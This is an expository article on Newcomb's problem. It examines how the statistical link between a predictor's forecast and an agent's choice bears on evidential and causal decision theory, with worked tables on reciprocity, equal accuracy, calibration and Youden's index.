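# The Ideal Predictor Assumption: When Prediction and Choice Depend on Each Other Symmetrically

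## What is a predictor problem, and why does the link between prediction and choice matter?

A predictor problem is a decision problem in which someone forecasts an agent's choice before she makes it, and her payoff depends on both the forecast and the choice. Philosophers and decision theorists study such problems because two plausible rules for choosing, which agree in most of ordinary life, can lead to opposite choices in them. How much the rules differ depends on how closely the forecast and the choice are linked. Under the ideal predictor assumption, this link is symmetric, meaning that the forecast is as good a guide to the choice as the choice is to the forecast.

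### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast what she would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. The agent knows these rules and knows the predictor has an excellent record, but she does not know the forecast. Nothing she does now can change what the boxes contain.

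| | Predictor said one box | Predictor said two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle in 1960. He never published it, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). Benford, who had worked with him, recalls that Newcomb would take one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about the puzzle from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal, at a cocktail party that Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended" (quoted in Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes*, 2002). Nozick wrote about the puzzle in his dissertation and in 1969 published the first discussion of it in print, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles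 of Choice".

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide about evenly over what it is. Readers of *Scientific American* were less evenly divided. Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) presented Nozick's review of their letters about an earlier column. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Five proposed some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that no such predictor could exist.

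### Conditional probability and dependence

Let A be the option the agent takes and S the option the predictor said she would take. A1 and S1 stand for one box, and A2 and S2 for two. P(S1 | A1) is the conditional probability that the predictor said one box, given that the agent takes one box. It is defined as P(S1 and A1) divided by P(A1), provided P(A1) is not zero. Over a long run of players, it is the share of one-boxers who the predictor said would take one box.

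Two facts are statistically dependent when learning one changes the probability of the other. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example that people who fly business class are generally richer than people who fly economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plane carries 100 passengers, and that 15 of the 20 in business class are rich and 8 of the 80 in economy are rich. A passenger picked at random is rich with probability 23/100, or 0.23. Learning that the passenger is in business class raises that probability to 15/20, or 0.75, so wealth and cabin class are dependent.

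Two features of the example matter for predictors. First, swapping the two facts changes the probability. The probability that a business-class passenger is rich is 15/20, or 0.75, but the probability that a rich passenger is in business class is 15/23, or about 0.65, because there are more rich passengers than business-class passengers. Second, being in business class is evidence of wealth but does not cause it, since nobody becomes rich by buying an upgrade.

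### Two rules for choosing

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability given that the agent does the act. For one-boxing, the agent multiplies $1,000,000 by P(S1 | A1) and $0 by P(S2 | A1), then adds the results. The agent does this for each option and chooses the one with the highest total. Ahmed's defence of the theory, *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), puts the advice as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Any good that an act indicates counts in its favour, whether the act causes that good or is merely a symptom of it. Conditional probabilities are useful in ordinary cases too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail. EDT avoids his mistake by taking into account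 that he is more likely to pass if he studies.

Causal decision theory (CDT) weighs outcomes by what the act would cause. It gives the student the same advice, since studying raises his chance of passing, but it ignores any dependence that does not come from the act's effects. In his *Letter to David Lewis* (written in 1972, printed in 1980), Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given the act with the probability that the state would obtain if the agent were to perform the act. He wrote that a person who chooses an act merely because it is evidence of something good behaves like an ostrich, changing the evidence while knowing that this does not change the facts. In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis (1988) called choosing this way an irrational policy of "managing the news".

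Nozick illustrated the complaint with a case. A man knows that his father was one of two men, one of whom died young of an inherited disease. The gene for the disease also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing it would be a sign that he carries the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick thought this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice is evidence about who his father was, but it cannot change that. Nozick conceded that a clear case does not by itself decide a difficult one, because whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder might also be a reason to decide it differently.

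### A predictor who is right 90% of the time

Suppose now that the predictor is right about 90% of the people who take one box and about 90% of the people who take two. Then P(S1 | A1) = 0.9 and P(S2 | A2) = 0.9, and the chances of error are 0.1 in each group. Assume also that the agent cares only about money, and values each extra dollar equally. EDT then gives:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
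- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

By this reckoning one-boxing is better by $799,000.

A causal decision theorist calculates the expected value of each act using p, the agent's present probability that the million is in the opaque box. The same p applies to both acts because neither affects the contents. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. If p is 0.9, for example, the values are $900,000 and $901,000. Game theorists say that two-boxing dominates because it yields $1,000 more whatever the predictor predicted, so the agent doesn't need to know p to choose.

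One-boxers reply that they are the ones who end up with the million. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered for two-boxers that they never had a choice about getting a million, because the box was already empty when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". This is the same point as in the business-class example. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that a friend who could see into the opaque box, and who wanted the agent to do as well as possible, would signal "take both" whether it was full or empty. The agent therefore already knows what the signal would be. Lewis did not think his reply should persuade a convinced one-boxer, and he called the matter a standoff.

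Both parties can accept the figure of 0.9, but they disagree about whether to use it when calculating expected utility. EDT's recommendation depends on it, and with these payoffs any accuracy above 50.05% in each group is enough to favour one box. The evidential case for one-boxing is therefore only as good as the conditional probabilities it uses, so it matters where those probabilities come from.

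### From a reputation to a table

The story does not give these probabilities. Nozick wrote only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) say in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that the 90% in their version is their own way of quantifying his phrase. Even "right 90% of the time" is only one number. The joint table, which lists the probability of every combination of prediction and choice, takes three, because its four entries sum to one. Someone who knows only the predictor's accuracy has to supply the other two.

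The table below shows three cases in which a predictor is right about exactly 900 of 1,000 players. All the figures are invented.

| What the 90% describes | A1 and S1 | A1 and S2 | A2 and S1 | A2 and S2 | EDT value, one box | EDT value, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group of choosers (500 take one box) | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Each kind of forecast (800 forecasts of one box) | 720 | 20 | 80 | 180 | about $973,000 | about $309,000 |
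| Only the overall score (every forecast is "one box") | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

If nine people in ten take one box, a predictor who says "one box" for everybody is right 90% of the time, like the others, but has no skill at telling one-boxers from two-boxers. The opaque box is always full, so taking one box is no evidence about its contents, and even EDT favours two boxes, by $1,000. CDT recommends two boxes in every case.

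The philosopher Isaac Levi raised the difficulty in 1975. As Schmidtz and Wright report his argument, a natural way to understand "right 90% of the time" is that 90% of the predictor's forecasts come true, or P(A1 | S1) = 0.9. The EDT calculation needs the converse, P(S1 | A1), and Levi proved that one does not entail the other. Accuracy by choice, P(S=a | A=a), is how often people who take option a were predicted to take it, while accuracy by prediction, P(A=a | S=a), is how often a forecast of option a comes true. In the case with 800 one-box forecasts, accuracy by prediction is 0.9 for both options, but accuracy by choice is about 0.97 for one-boxers and 0.69 for two-boxers.

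In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) deals with Levi's difficulty by stipulating that the predictor is right with the same probability R about people who take one box and people who take two. His reason is that this measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each option. The condition seems to capture what most writers have had in mind, and it rules out a predictor who says "one box" to everybody. But it is an addition to the story, and it doesn't determine how often a forecast of each kind comes true, which also depends on how many people take each option.

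Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree more deeply, about who controls which probabilities. Any joint table can be written as either P(S | A) × P(A) or P(A | S) × P(S). In the one-boxer's picture, the predictor's skill fixes P(S | A), and the player is free to set P(A). In the two-boxer's picture, the player sets P(A | S), which is the same whatever the prediction was, and the predictor sets only P(S). The two pictures cannot both be true of one game. For example, a player who takes both boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the prediction cannot be facing a predictor who is never wrong. Wolpert and Benford prove that the pictures also conflict for any predictor who is right more than half the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers, unless the player is certain to take one particular option. They conclude that the paradox comes from treating two different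 games as one.

Neal objects that the picture Wolpert and Benford assign to the two-boxer makes prediction and choice statistically independent, which ignores the one thing everyone knows about the predictor, that it has some skill. The objection looks right. The causal argument for two boxes, as worked above, assumed only that choosing does not move the money, which does not require independence. A choice can be excellent evidence about a box that it does not affect. Still, Wolpert and Benford are right that the usual telling does not specify the joint probabilities of prediction and choice, and that readers can fill them in incompatibly without noticing.

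The probabilities in the table can also depend on whose they are. Neal distinguishes those of an outside observer, who has the frequencies from past episodes, from those of the participant, who must judge the predictor's accuracy given everything she knows about herself. A predictor may be right about 90% of people, but the participant may have an unusual trait, shared by fewer than one person in ten, that makes its success with the others irrelevant to her. An observer could then correctly put 0.9 in the table, but the participant could not simply use the same number.

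"Ideal predictor" has no agreed definition in this literature. Here it means a predictor whose accuracy by choice equals its accuracy by prediction for every option, with the infallible predictor as the limiting case. The story of the two boxes does not include this assumption, and the predictor's good reputation does not establish it. We therefore need to ask what exactly someone assumes in saying that prediction and choice depend on each other symmetrically, and whether the observer with the records, the agent in front of the boxes, or neither is entitled to assume it.

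## What does it mean for prediction and choice to depend on each other symmetrically?

The claim that prediction and choice depend on each other symmetrically could mean any of three things. The simplest is that they are statistically dependent, which is symmetric by definition. The second is reciprocity, the condition that defines an ideal predictor, which requires accuracy by choice to equal accuracy by prediction for every option. The third is equal accuracy, which means that the predictor is as accurate with one-boxers as with two-boxers. A predictor can have any one of these properties without the other two.

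Writers on Newcomb's problem usually speak of accurate or perfect predictors instead, and they attach those words to different conditions.

### Statistical dependence

For one-boxing, the test of statistical dependence is whether P(A1 and S1) differs from P(A1) × P(S1). Exchanging A and S in this test changes nothing, so a prediction cannot depend statistically on a choice unless the choice also depends statistically on the prediction. Even the strength of the dependence is the same in both directions, if one measures it as a ratio:

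P(S1 | A1) / P(S1) = P(A1 | S1) / P(A1)

Both sides equal P(A1 and S1) / (P(A1) × P(S1)). In the plane example, learning either fact about a passenger multiplies the probability of the other by about 3.3.

These probabilities don't show which event came first or whether one influenced the other. Wolpert and Benford found that their analysis of the paradox doesn't change if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after the player has chosen. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), in which Yudkowsky and Soares propose a rival to EDT and CDT, also distinguishes purely statistical dependence from causal dependence and from a third kind, which they call subjunctive.

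The ideal predictor assumption must add to Newcomb's story something stronger than statistical dependence between prediction and choice. The two are statistically dependent whenever the predictor has some skill or is wrong more often than chance.

### The reciprocity condition

The reciprocity condition is P(S=a | A=a) = P(A=a | S=a) for every option a. The shared value may be higher for one option than for another. Suppose 30 of 40 players choose one box and 10 choose two, and the predictor correctly identifies 27 of the one-boxers and 7 of the two-boxers. It then predicts one box 30 times and is right 27 times, and predicts two boxes 10 times and is right 7 times. Accuracy is 0.9 for one box and 0.7 for two, whether it is calculated by choice or by prediction.

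In this example the predictor also names each option exactly as often as people choose it. This is no accident, as writing out the two definitions shows:

- P(S=a | A=a) = P(A=a and S=a) / P(A=a)
- P(A=a | S=a) = P(A=a and S=a) / P(S=a)

The numerators are identical, so if they are above zero, the fractions are equal exactly when the denominators are, that is, when P(A=a) = P(S=a). If each option is sometimes predicted correctly, reciprocity therefore holds exactly when the predictor predicts each option as often as people choose it.

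The proviso matters because a predictor who is always wrong meets the condition trivially. If 100 players in 1,000 take one box and the predictor is wrong about everybody, it says "one box" 900 times. Both accuracies are zero for both options, so they agree, although the totals are far apart. (If nobody takes an option, or the predictor never names it, one of the fractions has no value at all, a difficulty that becomes serious when two agents predict each other.)

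With two options, if the number of people who take one box equals the number predicted to, the joint table of predictions and choices is symmetric about its diagonal. The people who take one box are the one-boxers the predictor identified correctly plus those it mistook for two-boxers. The people predicted to take one box are the same correctly identified one-boxers plus the two-boxers it mistook for one-boxers. The two totals are therefore equal exactly when the predictor makes as many errors of one kind as of the other. Swapping the labels "prediction" and "choice" then leaves every entry in the table unchanged.

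Reciprocity also allows an agent who knows only P(A1 | S1) to use the same figure for P(S1 | A1), the substitution that Levi warned against.

Reciprocity does not imply that the predictor is any good. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 players take one box, and that the predictor picks 100 players by lot and predicts one box for them. On average, 10 of those 100 will be one-boxers. Both accuracies are then 0.1 for one box and 0.9 for two, so reciprocity holds even though the predictions have no connection with the choices. EDT values one box at $100,000 and two boxes at $101,000, so it recommends two. Anyone who assumes an ideal predictor to argue for one-boxing on evidential grounds must therefore also assume that the predictor has some skill.

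### Three options

With more than two options, reciprocity no longer makes the joint table symmetric. Suppose 100 people choose option 1, 100 choose option 2 and 100 choose option 3. The predictor correctly predicts the choices of 90 people in each group. For the remaining 10 in each group, it predicts 2 for those who choose 1, 3 for those who choose 2, and 1 for those who choose 3.

| | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 |
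|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Takes 2 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Takes 3 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Every row and every column adds up to 100, so the predictor names each option as often as people take it. Both accuracies are 0.9 for all three options. Yet the predictor said option 2 for ten of the 100 people who take option 1, and never said option 1 for anyone who takes option 2. So if a person takes option 1, there is a 10% chance that the predictor said 2, but if the predictor said 1, there is no chance that she takes 2.

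The difference can affect a decision. Suppose the predictor leaves $1,000 for anyone it predicts will take option 2, and a player is deciding between options 1 and 3. Option 1 gives her a 10% chance of the money, for an expected value of $100, and option 3 gives her no chance. If she exchanged prediction and choice in the table, as she safely could with two options, she would wrongly rank option 3 higher, because she would value option 1 using P(A=2 | S=1), which is zero, and option 3 using P(A=2 | S=3), which is 0.1.

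Matching totals guarantee a symmetric table only when there are two options. With n options, matching totals impose n − 1 independent equations on the table, because once all the totals but one agree, the last must agree too. A symmetric table has to satisfy n(n − 1)/2 equations, one for each pair of options. Both counts are one for two options, but they are two and three for three options, and four and ten for five. A symmetric table always meets the reciprocity condition, but as the number of options grows, reciprocity supplies a smaller share of the constraints needed for symmetry.

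### Equal accuracy

Neal assumes, partly for simplicity, that the predictor has the same accuracy, R, for one-boxers and two-boxers. He notes that the philosopher James M. Joyce allows the two accuracies to differ. For scenarios that someone could stage, Neal requires only that both accuracies be within a small margin of R.

Equal accuracy compares one-boxers with two-boxers, while reciprocity compares two ways of scoring the predictor on the same option. The two are easy to confuse because "right 90% of the time, whatever you do" sounds like a complete description of the predictor. Suppose R is 0.9 and 100 of 1,000 players take one box.

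| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Takes two boxes | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The predictor recognises 90 of the 100 one-boxers, so P(S1 | A1) is 0.9. But it also mistakes 90 of the 900 two-boxers for one-boxers. Only 90 of its 180 one-box predictions are correct, so P(A1 | S1) is 0.5, which means that half of the people who face a full box take both boxes. By contrast, 810 of its 820 two-box predictions are correct, or nearly 99%.

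Statistical dependence is still symmetric in this table. A forecast of one box raises the probability that the player takes one box from 0.1 to 0.5, and a choice of one box raises the probability of the matching forecast from 0.18 to 0.9. Both are fivefold increases, but the accuracies differ because the starting probabilities differ.

The example is typical. Let b be the share of players who take one box, and suppose that b lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that R is above one half. Forecasts of one box come from two sources, the one-boxers whom the predictor gets right and the two-boxers whom it gets wrong:

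P(S1) = bR + (1 − b)(1 − R)

Subtracting b from both sides and collecting terms gives:

P(S1) − b = (1 − R)(1 − 2b)

Some forecasts of each kind are correct, so reciprocity holds exactly when P(S1) equals b, which makes the right-hand side zero. That happens only if R is 1 or b is one half. So with two options, a fallible predictor can combine equal accuracy with reciprocity only if the players split evenly between the options.

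The equation also shows that a fallible predictor with equal accuracy for both options predicts the rarer one too often, because the same error rate produces more errors in the larger group. With R at 0.9 and b at 0.1, the excess is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08, which accounts for the 80 surplus one-box forecasts among 1,000 players.

The result depends on there being only two options, because with three, the predictor's errors about one group can be divided between the other two options. Suppose 200 people take option 1 and 100 each take options 2 and 3, and the predictor is right about 90% of each group. It makes 20 errors about the first group and 20 about the other two groups combined. If it divides the first 20 evenly between options 2 and 3, and predicts option 1 in the other 20 cases, it predicts option 1 for 200 people and each of the other options for 100. Equal accuracy and reciprocity then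 both hold, even though the options are not equally popular.

The next table compares four invented predictors. Each faces 1,000 players, 100 of whom take one box. In each pair of accuracies, the first is for one box and the second is for two boxes.

| Predictor | A1 and S1 | A1 and S2 | A2 and S1 | A2 and S2 | Accuracy by choice | Accuracy by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about 90% of each group | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.99 |
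| Says "one box" 100 times, with skill | 90 | 10 | 10 | 890 | 0.90, 0.99 | 0.90, 0.99 |
| Says "one box" 100 times, by lot | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.90 |
| Tosses a fair coin for each player | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.90 |

The skilled predictor who says "one box" 100 times meets the reciprocity condition but not the equal accuracy condition, because it is more accurate for two-boxers. The coin-tosser meets only the equal accuracy condition. Neal understands Levi to have taken "highly accurate" to mean a high overall share of correct predictions, which is 82% for the predictor who draws lots.

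EDT recommends one-boxing against both skilled predictors and two-boxing against the other two. Its recommendation depends on how much more often one-boxers than two-boxers get a forecast of one box, and neither reciprocity nor equal accuracy alone determines that difference. Reciprocity can still change how much is at stake. Under EDT, two-boxing has an expected payoff of $101,000 against the predictor who is right about 90% of each group, but only about $12,000 against the skilled predictor whose totals match, because a two-boxer is much less likely to find the box full through a mistaken forecast.

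The formula for the rate of one-box forecasts also appears in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which uses a version of Newcomb's problem to test programs that learn from rewards. The predictor reads the program's policy, which includes the probability p that the program will take one box, and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where α is the predictor's accuracy. This is the expression for P(S1) with p in place of b and α in place of R. With p at 0.1 and α at 0.9, it gives 0.18, or 180 one-box forecasts in 1,000.

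A "perfect" predictor in that paper has α equal to 1 and predicts one-boxing at the same rate as the program one-boxes. Reciprocity requires these rates to match, but matching rates do not ensure that individual forecasts are correct. If the forecast and the act are separate random draws, the perfect predictor is right only half the time when p is one half, and it is always right only if the program always makes the same choice.

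### Calibration

Calibration, a standard test of forecasters, is similar enough to reciprocity that the two can be confused. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) defines a predictor that announces probabilities as calibrated if events to which it gives a certain probability happen with that frequency. For example, 30% of the players to whom it gives a 30% chance of taking one box should do so.

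Simeone stresses that a calibrated predictor may be useless. A predictor that ignores all the evidence and always announces the base rate is still calibrated. If 100 of 1,000 players take one box, it would tell every player that the chance of one-boxing is 10%, which matches the actual frequency. We judge accuracy in his sense by comparing the announcements made to people who chose differently, and calibration by looking at what people who received the same announcement chose. This contrast has the same form as the one between accuracy by choice and accuracy by prediction.

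Newcomb's predictor names an option without giving a probability, so the test applies only once someone attaches a degree of confidence to each forecast. If an onlooker treats every forecast as 90% certain because the predictor is right about 90% of each group, the forecasts are badly calibrated. Forecasts of one box come true half the time, while forecasts of two boxes almost always come true. The onlooker can fix the calibration by treating them as 50% and 99% certain, respectively. But this doesn't change the forecasts, so reciprocity still fails, because the predictor still predicts "one box" 180 times for 100 one-boxers.

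The connection is closer when a calibrated predictor has to use its probabilities to name one option for each player. The probabilities it announces must average to the base rate, because among players given the same probability, that fraction takes one box. Suppose it gives 500 players a 20% chance of one-boxing and another 500 a 60% chance. Then 100 of the first group and 300 of the second take one box, which makes the base rate 40%, the average of the announced probabilities.

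If the predictor names the likelier option for each player, it predicts "one box" 500 times and is right 300 times. Its accuracy by choice for one box is 300/400, or 0.75, and its accuracy by prediction is 300/500, or 0.6. It could instead predict at random, with a 20% chance of predicting "one box" for each player in the first group and a 60% chance for each player in the other. On average it would then predict "one box" 400 times, the same as the number of one-boxers, and reciprocity would hold with both accuracies at 0.5. But it would be right about only 600 players, compared with 700 if it named the likelier option. A predictor that tries to be right as often as possible therefore has no general reason to meet the reciprocity condition, and may have to make fewer correct predictions to do so.

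Simeone proves that someone who treats a calibrated forecast as the true probability does as well, on average, as anyone can using that forecast alone. Calibration therefore helps a spectator who hears the forecast and wants to bet on the choice, but it does not help the player in front of the boxes, who never hears the forecast.

### Accuracy as a constraint

Sometimes only a model's mathematics reveals whether it assumes reciprocity, equal accuracy or infallibility. Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025), in *Partial Markov Categories*, attribute part of the problem to ordinary notation, which uses P for every probability and leaves the underlying model unstated. They count Newcomb's paradox among the puzzles whose solution depends on how the reader fills in the implicit details. In place of ordinary notation, they propose a diagrammatic algebra of random processes that may fail. Failure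 can express a constraint. For example, a process that compares two values fails when they differ, which removes those cases, and the remaining probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one.

They illustrate this with three prisoners, one of whom the governor has pardoned at random. Prisoner A asks the warden to name someone who will be executed. The warden will not name A, and picks B or C at random if A has the pardon. Before he answers, there are four possibilities: A has the pardon and he names B (probability 1/6), A has it and he names C (1/6), B has it and he names C (1/3), or C has it and he names B (1/3). His naming B rules out the two cases in which he names C. The remaining probabilities, 1/6 for A and 1/3 for C, add up to 1/2, so after rescaling, A's chance of having the pardon is still 1/3 and C's has risen to 2/3.

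*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023), an earlier version of this work, treats Newcomb's predictor in the same way. Its program draws the agent's choice and then the prediction, independently and with even chances, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The program next requires the prediction to equal the choice, which removes both kinds of error and leaves each correct combination with probability 1/2. Finally, it fixes the option being evaluated. With the paper's payoffs, one-boxing yields 1,000 units for certain and two-boxing yields 1.

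They call the predictor "very accurate" when stating the problem, and add that the evidential decision theorist wins the large prize almost every time. But the equality requirement allows no errors, so they are modeling an infallible predictor. In his doctoral thesis, *Monoidal Context Theory*, Román (2023) describes the predictor as "perfectly accurate", which fits the model better. He leaves open how often the agent and the predictor select each option, and the requirement eliminates errors whatever those frequencies are. For the causal reading, he removes the requirement, so the agent's choice and the prediction remain independent draws.

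Requiring the prediction to equal the choice filters out the outcomes where they differ, which can change the base rate. Suppose that agent and predictor each independently select one box with probability 0.1. Before the filter, they agree on one box with probability 0.01 and on two boxes with probability 0.81. After rescaling, only about 1.2% of agents take one box, instead of 10%. Anyone who uses this method with realistic base rates therefore has to check that the finished table still matches them.

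The framework can also represent fallible predictors, because Di Lavore and Román include a rule for graded evidence, which lowers the weight of a case without deleting it. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability 0.1, the prediction is equally likely to be one box or two, and the evidence gives a weight of 0.9 to agreement and 0.1 to disagreement. The rescaled probabilities are 0.09, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.81, which match the table in which the predictor names 180 one-boxers and is right about 90. The weighting rule is symmetric between prediction and choice, but the resulting probabilities are not, because choice and prediction had different distributions before the weighting.

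### The infallible predictor

If the predictor is never wrong, every off-diagonal cell of the joint table is zero. With 100 one-boxers among 1,000 players, the entries are 100, 0, 0 and 900. Everyone who takes an option was predicted to take it, and everyone predicted to take it does, so both accuracies are 1. Reciprocity and equal accuracy therefore both hold at any base rate. The table is also symmetric for any number of options, because its off-diagonal cells are all zero.

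A predictor that is perfect in only one direction can still make mistakes. It could recognise all 100 one-boxers but also mistake 90 two-boxers for one-boxers, in which case only 100 of its 190 forecasts of one box, or 53%, would come true. With two options, adding reciprocity makes such a predictor infallible. If P(S1 | A1) is 1, reciprocity makes P(A1 | S1) equal to 1 as well, so the predictor never mistakes a two-boxer for a one-boxer.

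A very accurate predictor can still be far from symmetric if one option is rare enough. Suppose R is 0.999 and one player in 1,000 takes one box. A million players then include 1,000 one-boxers and 999,000 two-boxers. The predictor recognises 999 of the one-boxers but also mistakes 999 two-boxers for one-boxers, so a forecast of one box is right exactly half the time. The same happens at any accuracy below 1 when the share of one-boxers equals the error rate.

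Even an infallible predictor's forecasts can be statistically independent of players' choices. If every player takes one box and the predictor says "one box" every time, one cell of the table has probability 1. Learning a player's choice then doesn't change the probability of the forecast, which was already certain, and P(S2 | A2) is undefined because nobody takes two boxes. The one-boxer in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) assumes that the predictor would also have been right if she had chosen differently, and no entry in this table supports or contradicts that assumption.

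## Does a good track record show that the assumption holds?

An agent facing the boxes knows the predictor's reputation but not the joint table. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, describes a being that has often predicted the agent's choices correctly and never, so far as she knows, incorrectly. It has also often been right about other people facing the same boxes, many of them similar to her. But Nozick does not give separate records for people who took one box and people who took two. If all 50 earlier players took two boxes and the predictor was right each time, its perfect record contains no evidence about how accurately it predicts one-boxers.

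Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, argued that the problem as told has no determinate solution. His objection works because evidential decision theory (EDT) requires the predictor's accuracy for each choice, which a good track record doesn't determine. This is true whether a good record means a high overall score, as Neal reads Levi, or forecasts that usually come true, as Schmidtz and Wright read him.

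### A predictor who always says "two boxes"

Suppose 10,000 people play, and 9,900 of them take both boxes. A predictor that says "two boxes" for everybody is right 99% of the time. But it is wrong about all 100 one-boxers, and it cannot tell the two groups apart any more than a predictor that says "one box" for everybody can. The opaque box is always empty, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes.

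Another predictor could make 100 errors in the same population and still recognise every one-boxer, if all its errors were about two-boxers. A score of 99% is therefore compatible with any accuracy for one-boxers from 0 to 1. Accuracy for two-boxers must be at least 0.98990, because the predictor can be wrong about at most 100 of the 9,900 two-boxers. If 9,900 people took one box instead, the two ranges would be reversed, so someone who knows the score but not the base rate cannot determine either accuracy.

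Forecasters have run into this problem in practice. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled his results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
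| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Opinion on Newcomb's problem is lopsided enough in some groups for the same trick to work. In a 2012 survey of readers of the web forum Less Wrong, 726 chose one box and 78 chose two, according to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* Among specialists in decision theory, 8 chose one box and 19 chose two. If these people acted as they answered, an unskilled predictor who always said "one box" would be right for about 90% of the forum's readers and 30% of the specialists.

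### What EDT needs

Let M be the prize that may be in the opaque box and K the smaller sum in the clear one. EDT values one box at M × P(S1 | A1). It values two boxes at K plus M times the chance that the predictor mistook a two-boxer for a one-boxer, which is 1 − P(S2 | A2). One-boxing is therefore better when:

M × P(S1 | A1) > K + M × (1 − P(S2 | A2))

Dividing by M and rearranging gives:

P(S1 | A1) + P(S2 | A2) − 1 > K/M

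The left-hand side is Youden's index, J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for assessing diagnostic tests. In medicine the two accuracies are sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, and specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, give the rule of thumb that a test is useful only if the two add up to more than 1. With Newcomb's usual payoffs, the predictor's two accuracies must add up to more than 1.001, so J must exceed 0.001.

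J is 1 for an infallible predictor and 0 for one who is equally likely to predict one-boxing for a one-boxer and a two-boxer. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* calls a test with a negative J misleading, because a positive result is then more likely when the condition is absent than when it is present.

The logician C. S. Peirce had reached the same formula in 1884, in response to Finley. As Murphy explains, Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random forecaster had made the rest, and he measured success by the infallible forecaster's share. For Finley's results, that share is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523.

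Peirce's picture also helps explain why EDT favors one-boxing. A Newcomb predictor with a J of 0.523 performs like one that predicts 52.3% of players perfectly and guesses about the rest without looking at them. When it guesses, the player's choice is no evidence about what is in the opaque box. The evidential advantage of one-boxing therefore comes entirely from the players it predicts perfectly. That advantage is J × M − K, or about $522,000 here.

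If the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, both conditional probabilities are R, so the condition becomes 2R − 1 > K/M, or R > 0.5005 with the usual payoffs. Neal notes that some versions of the problem make the large prize only ten times the small one, which raises the threshold to 0.55. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right with probability 0.6. Neal doubts this and thinks many would take only one. At that accuracy, EDT favours taking one box by $199,000.

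### Verdicts without either condition

EDT can recommend taking one box even if the predictor is usually wrong and meets neither equal accuracy nor reciprocity. Suppose 900 of 1,000 players take one box, and the predictor correctly identifies 270 of them, along with 80 of the 100 two-boxers. Only 35% of its predictions are correct. It is right for 30% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, so equal accuracy fails. It predicts one-boxing 290 times, although 900 players take one box, so reciprocity fails too. But a one-boxer has a 30% chance of finding the million and a two-boxer has a 20% chance, so J is 0.1. EDT therefore values taking one box at $300,000 and taking both at $201,000.

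A predictor who is right 99% of the time can thus leave EDT recommending two boxes, while one who is right 35% of the time can lead it to recommend one. The overall score becomes informative when someone compares it with the base rate. J is lowest when all the errors fall on the people who take the rarer option. If they make up 20% of players and the predictor is wrong about 10% of all players, it can be wrong about at most half of them, so J is at least 0.5. In general, provided the error rate is no greater than the share of players who take the rarer option:

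J ≥ 1 − (overall error rate) / (share of players who take the rarer option)

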